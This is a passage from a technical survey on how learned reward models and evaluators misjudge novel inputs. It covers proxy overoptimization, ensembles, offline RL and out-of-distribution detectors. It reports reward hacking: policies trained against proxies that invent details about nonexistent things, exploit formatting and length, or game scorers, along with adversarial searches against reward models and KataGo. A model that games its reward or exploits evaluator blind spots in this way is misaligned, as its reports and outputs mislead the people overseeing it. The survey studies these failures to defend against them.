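The gains on safety and reasoning were large and recurred with two other base models. Results on the harder chat questions were mixed. Crome did worse than RRM with Qwen2.5-7B, and also with Gemma-2-9B when the model scored each answer separately. Versions trained with some kind of tie did better than a version trained only on the rewritten pairs, which suggests that the rewrites alone do not remove the shortcuts.

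reWordBench is a better test of shortcuts. It alters RewardBench items without changing their meaning, for example by paraphrasing them or adding irrelevant text. The Gemma-based Crome model scored higher than competing models on 21 of the 23 alterations. But its accuracy on the altered items was still 19.8% lower than on the originals, compared with a drop of 21.5% for RRM, so most of the sensitivity to irrelevant changes remained.

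Rewriting an answer to change one attribute at a time can also create combinations that were missing from the data, for example by adding a second good trait to an answer that already has one. Srivastava and colleagues analyse an idealized case in which the true reward can include interactions between pairs of attributes. They prove that a learner can approximately recover this reward from enough perfect one-attribute rewrites, and that the number of irrelevant attributes makes little difference.

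After a verification step, Crome labels an upgraded answer as better than the original. This label can be wrong when parts interact, because improving one attribute doesn't always improve the whole. Clear and complete instructions make most answers better, but they make an answer about building a bomb worse. If the language model that writes the rewrites accounts for this, it can choose more suitable attributes for that question. The knowledge of how the parts interact then comes from that model, not from the preference data.

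### Searching for misjudged answers

Crome requires a person or a language model to name the attributes that matter. *Reward Models Can Improve Themselves* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) instead uses a method called REFORM to search directly for a reward model's errors.

The search for good answers that score too low uses a language model trained to give preferred answers. At each step, the language model supplies the most likely next words, and the search picks one that lowers the reward model's score while keeping the text fluent. The search for bad answers that score too high uses a language model trained on reversed preferences and picks words that raise the score. Both searches are applied to the 5% of training pairs that the reward model ranks most confidently. If a new good answer scores below the original bad one, or a new bad answer scores above the original good one, the pair is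 added to the training data in the correct order and the reward model is trained again.

REFORM was clearly better than random edits and attribute-based prompts at finding good answers that the reward model underrated. The simpler methods also worked for finding bad answers that it overrated, and REFORM had no clear advantage there. Overrated answers matter more once an optimizer is maximizing the score.

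Pathmanathan and Huang tested the retrained models on answers with added padding, capitalized harmful words, repeated phrases or misspellings. On average, accuracy fell less than it did for the original reward models, though capitalization was a slight exception. On unaltered answers, accuracy went from 63.28% before retraining to 62.69% after on one dataset, and from 68.75% to 67.01% on the other. Each dataset had 512 test pairs, so the differences are about three and nine pairs and could easily be due to chance.

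The alterations mix several kinds of shift. A misspelled word is a new part, while padding exploits a shortcut if the model favours length. The search may also find a novel combination of familiar parts, but it returns only the misjudged answer, so someone still has to compare that answer with the training data to find out what was missing.

REFORM's four robustness tests use fixed kinds of alteration and don't search for new failures in the retrained model, so new attacks might still succeed, as they did against the repaired KataGo. Pathmanathan and Huang don't claim universal robustness and note that generating every possible failure may be infeasible.

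### Newer models and judges

Researchers still considered shortcuts an unsolved problem in 2026. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, presented at ICLR that year, describes length as an inevitable bias, because more detailed answers tend to be both better and longer. It criticizes earlier remedies for addressing only a single bias or only simple linear correlations. These criticisms don't show how large the problem is in the strongest current models.

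Most of the reward models in these tests were built on language models released between 2023 and 2025 with ten billion parameters or fewer. A reward model built on a much stronger language model should recognize more errors, and the Schrödinger's cat example shows why that alone would reduce the influence of style. But its scores may not depend more on the prompt, because it can still achieve a low loss on most training pairs while ignoring the prompt.

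Some evaluators produce more than a single score. A generative judge is a language model that writes an assessment before it scores an answer or picks a winner, and a rubric judge checks the answer against a list of criteria. A judge that first writes down what the question asks for could notice that an answer about additive colors doesn't fit a question about subtractive ones. But writing an assessment doesn't guarantee that the judge will notice the mismatch, and Liu and colleagues cite earlier studies in which length also swayed language models acting as judges. The results above don't show whether the judges of 2026 close the gap on tests like Contrast Instructions and RM-Bench.

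A rubric judge that adds up points for separate criteria would give the poisonous pair of medicines full marks, however well it applied each criterion, unless one of them covered taking the two together. A judge that scores the prescription as a whole could do better if its pretraining text described the danger, even without any labelled examples of the pair.

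## What happens when designs and policies are optimized against a learned scorer

A reward model's errors matter most when an optimizer can find them. To measure their effect, researchers optimize against a learned score, called the proxy, and check the results with a more accurate measure, such as a simulator, a laboratory measurement or a much larger reward model. The two scores usually rise together at first. Later the proxy keeps rising while the more accurate score levels off or falls.

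Novel combinations are only one possible cause of this gap. The optimizer may have combined familiar traits in a way that was absent from the proxy's training data. But it may also have pushed a single trait beyond its range in that data, or produced more of something ordinary that the proxy already overrated. Few researchers designed their studies to tell these cases apart.

### Gold and proxy reward models

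Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran the standard version of this experiment in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They replaced human raters with a reward model of six billion parameters, called the gold model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on most of those pairs. Finally, they optimized a language model against each proxy and scored its answers with the gold model.

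For best-of-n sampling, the gain in gold score closely followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}},$$

where $\alpha$ describes how fast quality improves at first and $\beta$ how fast the improvement wears off. The gain peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is gone at twice that distance. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, for instance, the peak comes at 6.25 nats, or the best of about 1,400 answers. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, with $\ln d$ in place of the $d$ inside the brackets.

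Simple noise can't explain the decline. Suppose the proxy score is the true value plus an independent error, both normally distributed with equal variance. Each extra point of proxy score then adds half a point of true value on average, however high the score goes, so harder selection never makes the answers worse. Gao and colleagues conclude that the errors must have some other form. They expect the decline to come mainly from answers outside the proxy's training distribution.

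One example is a proxy that learns to reward length because longer answers were always better in training, and keeps rewarding it past the point where length helps. An answer longer than any in the training data is novel in its length alone, so this example doesn't require a new combination of familiar parts. To find out which kind of novelty caused the decline in quality, one could take the answers produced after quality peaked and keep only those whose length, formatting and other traits each stay within the training range. If the proxy overrates these answers too, the next step is to check which pairs of traits were missing from the training comparisons.

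Training four times on the same comparisons didn't change the gold score, but training once on four times as many comparisons raised it substantially. New comparisons add new combinations and also average out chance errors, so either could explain the improvement.

### Newer reward models

The same pattern appears in two papers from 2026. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* compares three reward models in best-of-n sampling with up to 405 answers per prompt. The answers chosen by the ordinary Bradley–Terry model had the highest proxy scores of the three but the lowest gold scores. *Rubric Dropout* reports on a model trained on medical questions with rewards based on rubrics. The model's gold score on a different set of health questions peaked at 31.2% after about 240 steps, then fell while its proxy score climbed to 72%.

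The most detailed recent measurements come from Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*. They trained small Qwen and Llama language models against proxies built from the same two model families, and averaged two larger reward models to get the gold score. Their main measure is the share of the proxy's gain that the gold score doesn't match,

$$1 - \frac{\text{gain in gold score}}{\text{gain in proxy score}}.$$

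After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, this share was between 41% and 66%. The gold score mostly levelled off instead of falling, which Wang, Du and colleagues attribute to the KL penalty. So a large part of the improvement was real, though the optimizer also exploited the proxy.

They then asked the models neutral factual questions and roughly 300 questions about studies, laws, novels and other things that don't exist. An honest answer to the second kind is that the model can't verify the item.

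| Language model | Factual questions left unanswered | Invented details about nonexistent things |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before reinforcement learning | 10% | 83% |
| Llama, before reinforcement learning | 21% | 95% |
| Qwen, trained against the Qwen proxy | 10% | 97% |
| Llama, trained against the Qwen proxy | 10% | 100% |
| Qwen, trained against the Llama proxy | 67% | 17% |
| Llama, trained against the Llama proxy | 98% | 30% |

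Neither proxy could check facts. The Qwen proxy gave higher scores to confident details, and the models trained against it kept inventing them. Models trained against the Llama proxy usually avoided the question, typically by explaining how to look up the answer.

These failing answers had familiar parts. Both starting models already invented details most of the time, and both had written some of the answers used to train the proxies. The Qwen proxy also scored invented details higher than honest uncertainty in answers written before any reinforcement learning, so optimization could exploit this error without producing unusual text. But few training prompts were about things that don't exist, so the pairing of a confident answer with a nonexistent subject may have been new to the proxies. Training a proxy on comparisons about invented subjects, then testing it on other invented subjects,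 would help show whether the rarity of this pairing caused the error. If the proxy still scored made-up details higher, that rarity would not be the main problem, and the proxy would probably lack the knowledge to tell what exists.

Models also exploited formatting, an equally ordinary trait. Wang, Du and colleagues removed the formatting from answers and scored them again. For the Qwen model trained against the Qwen proxy, formatting accounted for 35% of the unmatched gain. It accounted for none when they only picked the best of many answers from the starting model. Reinforcement learning must therefore have moved the answers toward a use of formatting that the starting model rarely produced. The experiment doesn't show whether the new answers had more formatting or combined it with other traits in new ways. In three public series of 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, formatting became more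 common during preference training.

More training data reduced the unmatched share of the gain. With best-of-64 selection, that share was 42% for proxies trained on 5,000 pairs, 25% with 20,000 pairs, and 17% with 80,000.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how the best achievable gold score depends on the number of comparisons, $M$. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters and their proxies have 0.6 to 4 billion. For each proxy, they found the highest gold score reached with up to 8,192 samples. This peak score grew roughly as $\sqrt{\ln M}$. If it were exactly proportional, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only about 40%. For the smallest proxy, a curve in $\ln M$ fit almost as well, but both fit far better than growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$.

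Their theory derives this law by assuming no compositional generalization. Each answer has its own independent true value, so comparisons between some answers reveal nothing about any other. The real proxies generalized better than this, since they ranked answers to prompts absent from their training. So a good fit to the formula doesn't mean that reward models fail on every new combination, though it does suggest that collecting more comparisons of the same kind is a slow way to make harder optimization safe.

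### Ensembles and weight averaging

One common defence is to train several reward models and combine their scores. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five on the same data with different random seeds. They tried averaging the five scores, taking the lowest, and subtracting a penalty for disagreement from the average. When the combined score was used to pick the best of up to 12,500 answers, ensembles raised the final gold score by about 30% over a single reward model. The gain was about 75% when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. Taking the lowest score or penalizing disagreement also prevented the gold score from declining. In reinforcement learning, these two methods also needed a small KL penalty to prevent this decline. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which reduced performance considerably.

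Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, studied why ensembles help and where they stop helping. They pretrained five copies of a language model that differed only in their random seeds, then trained five reward models from each copy. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. Yet two reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed on the best of 16 answers more than half the time, on both summarization and helpfulness. Reward models from other pretraining runs also gave the winners markedly lower scores than the model that had chosen them, which suggests the models weren't just choosing between equally good answers.

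This is direct evidence that preference data leave many scores undetermined, as they left $c$ undetermined in the two-trait example. Ensembles work because their models can fill in those scores differently. If five models happen to learn different values of $c$, their disagreement is a warning, and the lowest score is a cautious guess. But if all five add up the values of the traits, they all give the bad pair a score of 2, so the average and the lowest score are both 2 and there is no disagreement to penalize.

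In general, suppose each model's error is the sum of a shared error with variance $\tau^2$ and an independent one with variance $s^2$. The average of $k$ models then has an error variance of

$$\tau^2 + \frac{s^2}{k}.$$

Suppose each reward model's error has a part shared by all the models and a part independent of the others, each with variance 1. Averaging five models reduces the total variance from 2 to 1.2, and no number of models can bring it below 1. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that the average of many reward models approaches the true reward if the models are right on average, but a shared error breaks that condition. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that disagreement among the models doesn't reveal a shared error either.

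Eisenstein and colleagues found such shared errors in practice. Ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs did better than ensembles from a single run, but neither kind eliminated the problem. Models trained for factual summaries still wrote summaries that were too short, and models trained for helpfulness overused stock answer formats. In one example, every reward model in the ensemble gave a positive score to a long reply that didn't address the request. The detailed reply and the request are both of familiar kinds, so this example resembles the mismatched questions and answers in Contrast Instructions. Scoring the same reply with a request it does answer would show whether the reward models had ignored the mismatch.

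Using models from different developers doesn't guarantee independent errors. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), the reward was the average judgment of four language models from different developers, one of which was the model in training. That model's accuracy on school mathematics problems improved at first, then declined while the reward kept rising. Wang, Du and colleagues rewarded a model with the lower of two scores, one from a Qwen proxy and one from a Llama proxy. Language-model judges preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's 61.4% of the time, compared with 66.6% after training against the Qwen proxy alone. The answers also became much longer. Both proxies may have overrated length, so that even the lower score rewarded it.

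Weight averaging is an alternative that needs less compute because it combines the reward models' parameters into a single network. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) averaged up to ten reward models trained from the same pretrained model. A language model trained against the averaged model won 79.4% of comparisons with one trained against a single reward model. Averaging more models also delayed the decline in quality and made it less severe.

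Ramé and colleagues argue that this is partly because averaging keeps what all the training runs learned and weakens what each run memorized separately. That helps against mislabelled examples, which different runs memorize in different ways. By the same logic, averaging should preserve a shortcut that every run learned. The method also requires the models to share their pretraining, although Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles were more robust when their members came from different pretraining runs.

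### Robots that optimize a learned reward

Simulated robots are easier to study because the true reward is known exactly. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward networks on 52,326 comparisons between recordings of robot behaviour. The robots had to reach a target, feed a person with a spoon or scratch an itch on a person's arm. The networks ranked new recordings very accurately, but robots trained to maximize the networks' scores did badly.

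| Task | Accuracy on test comparisons | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

Poor training of the robots wasn't the cause, because the learned reward gave the failing behaviour a higher score than the successful behaviour.

In the feeding task, nearly every recording showed the spoon approaching the mouth from the front. The reward network learned to give higher scores to smaller *signed* distances between spoon and mouth, which are positive in front of the face and negative behind it. This works as well as the true distance when the spoon is in front of the face, but it gives an even higher score to a spoon behind the person's head. Almost no recording showed the spoon there, so the cause is a new or very rare value of a single feature, and checking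 features one at a time would have revealed it.

The reaching task is harder to classify. The network correctly ranked a folded arm below a successful reach, but it gave a very high score to an arm that folded and then spun fast. Folding was familiar, so spinning while folded may have been a novel combination, but the robot may also have spun faster than in any recording. Tien and colleagues measured a large overall shift between the training recordings and the optimized behaviour, which fits either explanation. If the robot were retrained with each joint speed and angle limited to its range in the recordings and still preferred some useless motion, the combination would be the more likely cause.

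Irrelevant inputs contributed to the failure. The true reward for reaching doesn't depend on joint angles or speeds, and removing them from the network's input greatly improved the robot's performance.

Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built a task that comes closer to a pure novel combination. An agent carries a glass of water across a grid to a goal. The water ripples while the agent moves and calms when the agent stops. In recordings where the agent walks straight to the goal and stops, calm water coincides with success. But the agent can stop anywhere. If it stops away from the goal, the result is a new pairing of calm water with a location, though each is familiar separately.

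Ordinary preference learning sometimes produced a model that rewarded calm water instead of reaching the goal. On the simplest version of the task, the true reward averaged 12.9 over five runs, with a standard deviation of 8.2, largely because only some runs failed in this way. Another version had obstacles that could stop the agent in random places, which added some examples of calm water away from the goal. Results still varied widely, with an average of 7.2 and a standard deviation of 6.6. Occasional counterexamples may therefore not be enough to prevent this failure, although the obstacles also make the task harder.

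### Actions that the data never paired with a state

Offline reinforcement learning trains an agent on a fixed set of recordings, without letting it try anything new. Many methods estimate the value $Q(s, a)$ of taking action $a$ in state $s$ by adjusting it toward

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a'),$$

where $r$ is the recorded reward, $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ discounts future reward. The maximum covers every possible action $a'$, including actions that nobody took in state $s'$. The calculation therefore regularly asks for the value of a novel combination, like the pairings missing from the Push-T recordings, and picks the most flattering estimate.

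Suppose each state offers ten equally good actions but the data include only one of them, and the estimates for the other nine have errors with a standard deviation of one point. The largest of these nine errors averages about 1.5 points. Each estimate also builds on the inflated estimate for the next state, so with $\gamma = 0.99$ the inflation can grow to nearly 150 points.

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, called this problem extrapolation error and tested it with simulated walking robots. In one experiment, two agents learned at the same time, with the same method and from the same data, but only one chose the actions. The agent that didn't choose them did much worse, because it couldn't try the actions it overrated and discover its mistakes.

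Their remedy restricts an agent to actions similar to those recorded in similar states, and it performed much better on fixed data. This supports the view that unfamiliar pairings of state and action cause the inflation, since the remedy limits those pairings. But the remedy also excludes actions that are unusual in every state. A clearer test would compare it with a rule that allows any recorded action, whatever the state. If the values still inflated under that rule, the pairings would be the cause.

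### DNA sequences, materials and robot shapes

Some of the clearest successes come from designing DNA. One Design-Bench problem is to find a sequence of eight bases that binds strongly to a certain protein. Laboratory measurements cover all $4^8 = 65{,}536$ possible sequences, and the learner trains on the weaker-binding half. Every base occurs at every position in that half, so a better sequence can only be a new combination of familiar parts. Several methods, including simply following the learned score uphill, found sequences that bind far more strongly than any in their training data.

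The task suits a learned scorer well. The training data covers half of all possible sequences, which is unusually dense and shows how most small groups of bases behave together. The optimizer also has little room to leave the range of the data, since every sequence has eight positions and only four bases can fill them. Robot shapes have continuous measurements, such as leg length, so a search can move beyond the range of the data as well as recombine what lies inside it. Unless the designer keeps each measurement within its training range, a poor result on those tasks could come from either out-of-range measurements or new combinations.

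For some materials and proteins, the benchmark's "true" value comes from another learned model, because nobody can make and measure every new design. A superconductor that gets a high score from both the scorer and the benchmark's model might be a real improvement, or both might overrate it in the same way, as the members of an ensemble can. Making the material and measuring it would show which is the case.

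Conservative objective models, which Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2021, are trained to avoid overrating designs. The method repeatedly searches for designs that the current model scores highly, then trains the model to lower their scores relative to designs in the data. It performed well on many Design-Bench tasks. But it lowers the scores of the designs it finds whether or not they are bad, so it can also hide a good new combination. The functional graphical models of Kuba and colleagues are a more recent attempt to avoid this.

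Design-Bench also usually reports the best of 128 proposed designs, after checking each one's true value. A laboratory that can test 128 sequences loses little if most of them are overrated, as long as one is excellent. A language model trained against a reward model normally gives each user a single answer, and nobody measures its true value first.

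## Detecting unseen combinations and covering them in training

Developers can add a missing combination to the training data, or they can choose not to trust the evaluator's score when the combination turns up in use. Either way, they first have to notice that it is missing. The difficulty depends on how many parts they check at a time.

### A gap that no pair reveals

Suppose a hospital's records cover three medicines and mark each one 1 if the patient took it and 0 if not, so 011 means the patient took the second and third. Every patient in the records took either none of the three (000) or exactly two (011, 101 or 110). These four cases include both values for every medicine and all four combinations for every pair. The first two medicines, for example, appear as 00, 01, 10 and 11. If a doctor now prescribes all three (111), a monitor that checks only single medicines and pairs reports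 nothing new, even though no patient in the records took all three.

If taking none of the three medicines is worth 0 and each pair is worth 4, an additive evaluator gives each medicine 2 points and the trio 6, its highest score. The records would look the same if the trio were deadly, because they include no one who took all three.

Counting how often each pair occurs doesn't help either. If the four recorded cases are equally common, each of the four possible combinations for any two medicines occurs in a quarter of them. The same is true of the four unrecorded cases (001, 010, 100 and 111), so all the patients could switch from recorded cases to unrecorded ones without changing the frequency of any medicine or pair.

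A check of triples would detect the switch, but the same construction can defeat checks of any size. For example, there are 512 strings of ten 0s and 1s with an even number of 1s. Across these strings, any nine positions take every combination of values equally often, but every string with an odd number of 1s is missing. Whether a gap is hidden therefore depends on the check. Counting pairs reveals that pink elephants are missing, but finding that the odd strings are missing requires comparing all ten positions together.

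### Listing the missing combinations

Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker (2021) report in *Combinatorial Coverage Difference Measurement* that one or two parameters cause most software failures, and that progressively fewer failures involve three or more. Software testers therefore often use a covering array, a small set of tests that contains every combination of values for any $t$ parameters. The four recorded cases above are the smallest covering array for all pairs among three two-valued parts, so a tester could use those four cases and never try 111.

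Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) adapted this idea to compare datasets for machine learning. Let $D_S^t$ be the set of all $t$-way combinations that occur in the training data and $D_T^t$ the set that occur in the data met in use. The measure is the share of combinations met in use that are missing from training:

$$\frac{|D_T^t \setminus D_S^t|}{|D_T^t|}.$$

The three single values and three pairs in the prescription 111 all occur in the records, so the measure is 0 for $t = 1$ and $t = 2$. Its only triple does not occur in them, so the measure is 1 for $t = 3$. The list of missing combinations is more useful than the share because a developer can see from it what to examine.

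In *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) tested the measure on handwritten digits, training a network on upright digits and testing it on rotated ones. They described each image by four parts: the digit, whether its shape contains a closed loop, how dark the image is, and which of 25 regions it falls into when another network compresses it. They then separated the images whose pairs of parts had all occurred in training from those with at least one pair that had not.

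| Rotation | Images with a missing pair | Accuracy, no pair missing | Accuracy, some pair missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 1.6% | 96% | 81% |
| 45° | 17% | 49% | 18% |
| 90° | 32% | 21% | 9% |

Images with a missing pair were clearly harder, but novelty may not be the reason. A 4 that falls into a region where no 4 fell in training probably looks like another digit, which would make it difficult anyway. Two of the four parts also come from the correct label, so anyone using the monitor in deployment would need the right answer before they could decide whether to trust the network.

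The overall share of missing pairs stayed between 5% and 10% at every angle while accuracy fell from 95% to 17%, so it gave almost no warning of the drop. The reverse measure, the share of training pairs missing from the rotated images, rose steadily as accuracy fell, but it doesn't measure how much of the new data is unfamiliar.

*Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics* (Cody and Freeman, 2023) used this reverse measure on six small datasets, including wines, cars and tumours. In almost every case, the measure differed between the examples a classifier got right and those it got wrong. However, the classifiers were usually right more often than wrong, and a larger set contains more combinations, so part of the difference may come from set size. Cody and Freeman also redefined the parts with methods that move examples of different classes further apart. The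 difference grew in 10 of 18 comparisons, stayed the same in five and shrank in three, all three on the same dataset. How well the measure works therefore depends on how the input is divided into parts.

For a board position or an essay, nobody has an agreed list of parts. A longer list makes an omission less likely, but the number of combinations grows steeply. With $n$ parts that each have $v$ values, there are

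$$\binom{n}{t} v^t$$

combinations of $t$ parts. A hundred yes-or-no traits give 19,800 combinations of two, about 1.3 million of three and 76 billion of six.

### Detectors that need no list of parts

Many detectors learn what familiar inputs look like instead of counting named combinations. Some estimate how likely an input is under a model of the training data. Others measure how far the input's internal features are from those of training examples. Still others use a model's uncertainty or the disagreement among several models.

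*Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested such detectors on familiar parts in unfamiliar arrangements. One test used an image generator to create objects with a part in an impossible position, such as a cup with its handle inside. Another regrouped ordinary photographs so that the familiar and unfamiliar classes had similar parts in different arrangements. The table gives the AUROC, on which guessing scores 50%.

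| Detector | Ordinary benchmark | Regrouped photographs | Impossible objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to known classes (MCM) | 90.2% | 68.8% | 54.5% |
| Ensemble (COOK) | 90.8% | 56.3% | 58.3% |
| Parts and their arrangement (CoOD) | 96.2% | 75.4% | 94.2% |

The two standard detectors worked well on the ordinary benchmark, which consists mostly of things the classifier was never meant to recognize, but performed close to chance on the impossible objects. Most of the other detectors in the comparison did about as badly. A good result on an ordinary benchmark is therefore little evidence that a detector will flag a novel combination.

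In CoOD, the method Liu and colleagues propose, a language model lists the parts of each class, and the detector finds those parts in the image. It checks whether each part looks right, then compares their positions with those in the best-matching training image. CoOD's success supports the idea that the other detectors lack information about arrangement, though it again relies on a list of parts. It does much better on generated images than on photographs. When set to accept 95% of normal images, it still accepted 46% of the impossible objects and 67% of the regrouped photographs.

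*Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (Dai, Chen and Yu, 2026) presents a detector that records which objects occur together. It divides an image into regions, assigns each region to a known class, and checks whether the same set of classes, with the same number of regions for each, occurred in training. The set had occurred in training for 54.9% of normal test images, but was new for 67.9% of images from a very different collection.

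This detector mostly uses odd combinations as a sign of unfamiliar objects. It has no penguin class, so it may assign one region of a penguin to a similar bird and another to a camel, and this combination is new because the penguin is new. Dai and colleagues judge images with unseen combinations by how confidently the network recognizes at least one region, rather than rejecting them all.

Both of these experiments use images. Comparable tests on reward models or value networks do not seem to have been published.

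### What the evaluator's own features leave out

A detector that reads only an evaluator's internal features can't detect a difference that those features don't record. Suppose the evaluator's only feature for a prescription is the sum of its medicines' expected benefits. Two medicines that are poisonous together, with expected benefits of 3 and 4, get 7. A third medicine that is safe and common in the records also gets 7 when prescribed alone. The two prescriptions have identical features, so the detector must accept both or reject both.

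Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, show that trained networks have this problem. They trained a network to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks, then used a standard measure of feature distance to detect pictures of dogs. The AUROC was 53.7%, barely better than guessing. The network had never needed to tell cats from dogs, so its features for the two overlapped. They also trained a simple classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, which gave it information no real detector would have. It still couldn't clearly separate familiar from unfamiliar images on difficult datasets.

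Dogs are a new class rather than a novel combination, but the same reasoning applies to an evaluator. Training favors features that help predict the evaluator's labels. If no label depended on whether two traits occurred together, training did not push the evaluator to represent their co-occurrence. Its features are therefore most likely to leave out the interactions it never learned.

Other detectors have related weaknesses. Model uncertainty measures doubt about the answer, not whether the input is unfamiliar. KataGo, for example, estimated a 99% chance of winning when it had a doomed group. Comparing several evaluators can fail because they may all compute the same wrong sum. A likelihood model can also miss an unseen combination. If it matches the frequency of each medicine and each pair but otherwise assumes as little as possible, it gives all eight cases in the hospital example a probability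 of 1/8, including both the deadly trio and taking nothing.

The forum discussion *Is there a ML agent that abandons it's utility function out-of-distribution* reached a similar point. One participant proposed that a factory robot should shut down whenever a network trained on its usual surroundings can't compress its sensor data, so it would stop if it opened an emergency exit and met bright daylight. Another replied that the network might compress the data from a new machine on the factory floor well, but to the wrong point, so the robot would treat the machine as something familiar.

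The first participant then suggested adding up the robot's prediction errors over time and shutting it down if the total grew unusually large. This can catch a mistake in a situation that looked familiar at the start, but only after something unexpected has happened. It would work for a Go engine whose estimate drops sharply when it loses a group, though too late to save that game. It can't help a reward model that scores essays, because essays have no final result to check the score against.

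### When nearly everything is new

A detector can also be too sensitive. Take the ten-field form again, with ten options per field and a million random training examples. Suppose the detector flags a new form if the values in any $t$ of its fields never appeared together in training.

| Fields checked together | Average appearances in training | New forms flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100 | practically none |
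| 5 | 10 | about 1% |
| 6 | 1 | practically all |

The monitor raises no alarms when $t$ is four but raises them constantly when $t$ is six. At six, an average new form contains about 77 combinations missing from training, and most of them probably make no difference to the form's value.

Cody and colleagues' results on digits show the same effect. In a broader version of their test, they counted an image as new if it fell into the same region as any image with a missing pair. At a rotation of 90°, this rule flagged 86% of the images. The network classified 18% of those correctly and 14% of the rest, so the rule no longer identified the harder images.

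A moderately good detector produces mostly false alarms when harmful combinations are rare. Suppose one output in 10,000 is harmful and a detector performs as CoOD did on the impossible objects, catching 54% of harmful outputs and wrongly flagging 5% of the others. Among a million outputs, it would catch 54 of the 100 harmful ones and raise about 50,000 false alarms. A person who checked every alarm would find about one harmful output per 930 alarms.

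A more useful monitor would report only novelty that could change the value. Coverage methods don't do this by themselves. *TestifAI* (2026) notes that these methods are designed to produce diverse tests and don't predict how an interaction will affect a model's behaviour. If developers knew which parts interact, as in the graphs of Kuba and colleagues, they could have the monitor check only those groups. On a form whose value depends only on pairs of fields, the monitor would then raise no alarms, because every pair occurs in training. But if the developers' graph showed the three medicines only as three separate pairs, the monitor would miss a new combination of all three.

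Developers can also reduce the work by checking only the winning outputs, since best-of-100 sampling discards 99 of every 100 answers. Comparing winners with random candidates can show whether selection favours combinations missing from the evaluator's training data. About 1% of random new forms contain a missing five-way combination, so a rate of 20% among winners would show that it does. Those winners might still be excellent, so someone would have to check a sample of them.

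Comparing rates also helps with inputs that are rare in training but not absent. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) points out that no detector can be perfect when the familiar and unfamiliar distributions overlap. One large ring on a Go board could come from an ordinary game or from an attack, but a ring in every game is strong evidence of an attack.

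### Choosing what to add to the training data

Once developers have a list of missing combinations, they still have to choose which ones to label. For combinations of only a few parts, a planned set needs far fewer examples than a random one. In the ten-field form, covering every pair takes at least 100 forms, while about 840 random forms would still miss one pair on average.

Examples with missing combinations aren't always the best ones to learn from, though. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (Katragadda, Cody and colleagues, 2023) compared ways of choosing which examples to label in six small datasets. One method chose examples with many feature combinations, of up to six features each, that were missing from the labelled data. Another chose the examples that a random forest, a type of classifier, was least certain about. A third multiplied the two measures. The random forest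 and two other classifiers were trained on the chosen data. The table gives median scores on a scale where the worst method on a dataset gets 0.

| Basis for choosing examples | Random forest | Decision tree | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| Missing combinations | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| Uncertainty | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Both together | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.91 |

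Selecting examples by missing combinations alone did worse than random selection for two of the three classifiers, but weighting those combinations by uncertainty worked well. The scale exaggerates the differences. With a better classifier, the combined method beat random selection by less than 2% in most cases and by 6.3% at most. These scores also measure average performance, which hardly changes when a classifier corrects a rare and serious error.

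Cody and colleagues had a similar result with rotated digits. Continuing to train the network only on images with missing pairs didn't improve its accuracy. Mixing 50 or 100 such images into a random sample led to lower accuracy than the random sample alone, while mixing in images from the same regions, whether or not they had a missing pair, led to higher accuracy. One explanation they offer is that isolated odd examples distort the network's rule for other images, while more ordinary neighbours help connect the odd examples to what the network has already learned.

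Knowledge about interactions can narrow the choice much further. A thousand medicines form 499,500 pairs. If 30 of them slow breathing, and the danger comes from combining two of those, only 435 pairs need attention. This approach works only if someone knows the mechanism, and it will miss dangers that arise in other ways.

Adversarial search needs no list of parts or mechanisms, because it looks directly for inputs that the evaluator scores wrongly. It needs a reliable way to check the true value, such as the result of a Go game. It finds shortcuts and novel parts as well as novel combinations, and tends to return whichever error is easiest to reach. Adding the attacks it found to KataGo's training protected KataGo against known attacks but not new ones. Pathmanathan and Huang's directed search was not clearly better than simpler methods at finding answers that the evaluator overrated.

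It would be useful to compare coverage and adversarial search directly, with the same number of new labels for each. The two may work best together, because coverage can identify combinations that a search hasn't reached, and a search can find which missing combinations the evaluator overrates. The test afterwards should use a fresh adversary, as Tseng and colleagues did with KataGo.

### Broader training sets for alignment

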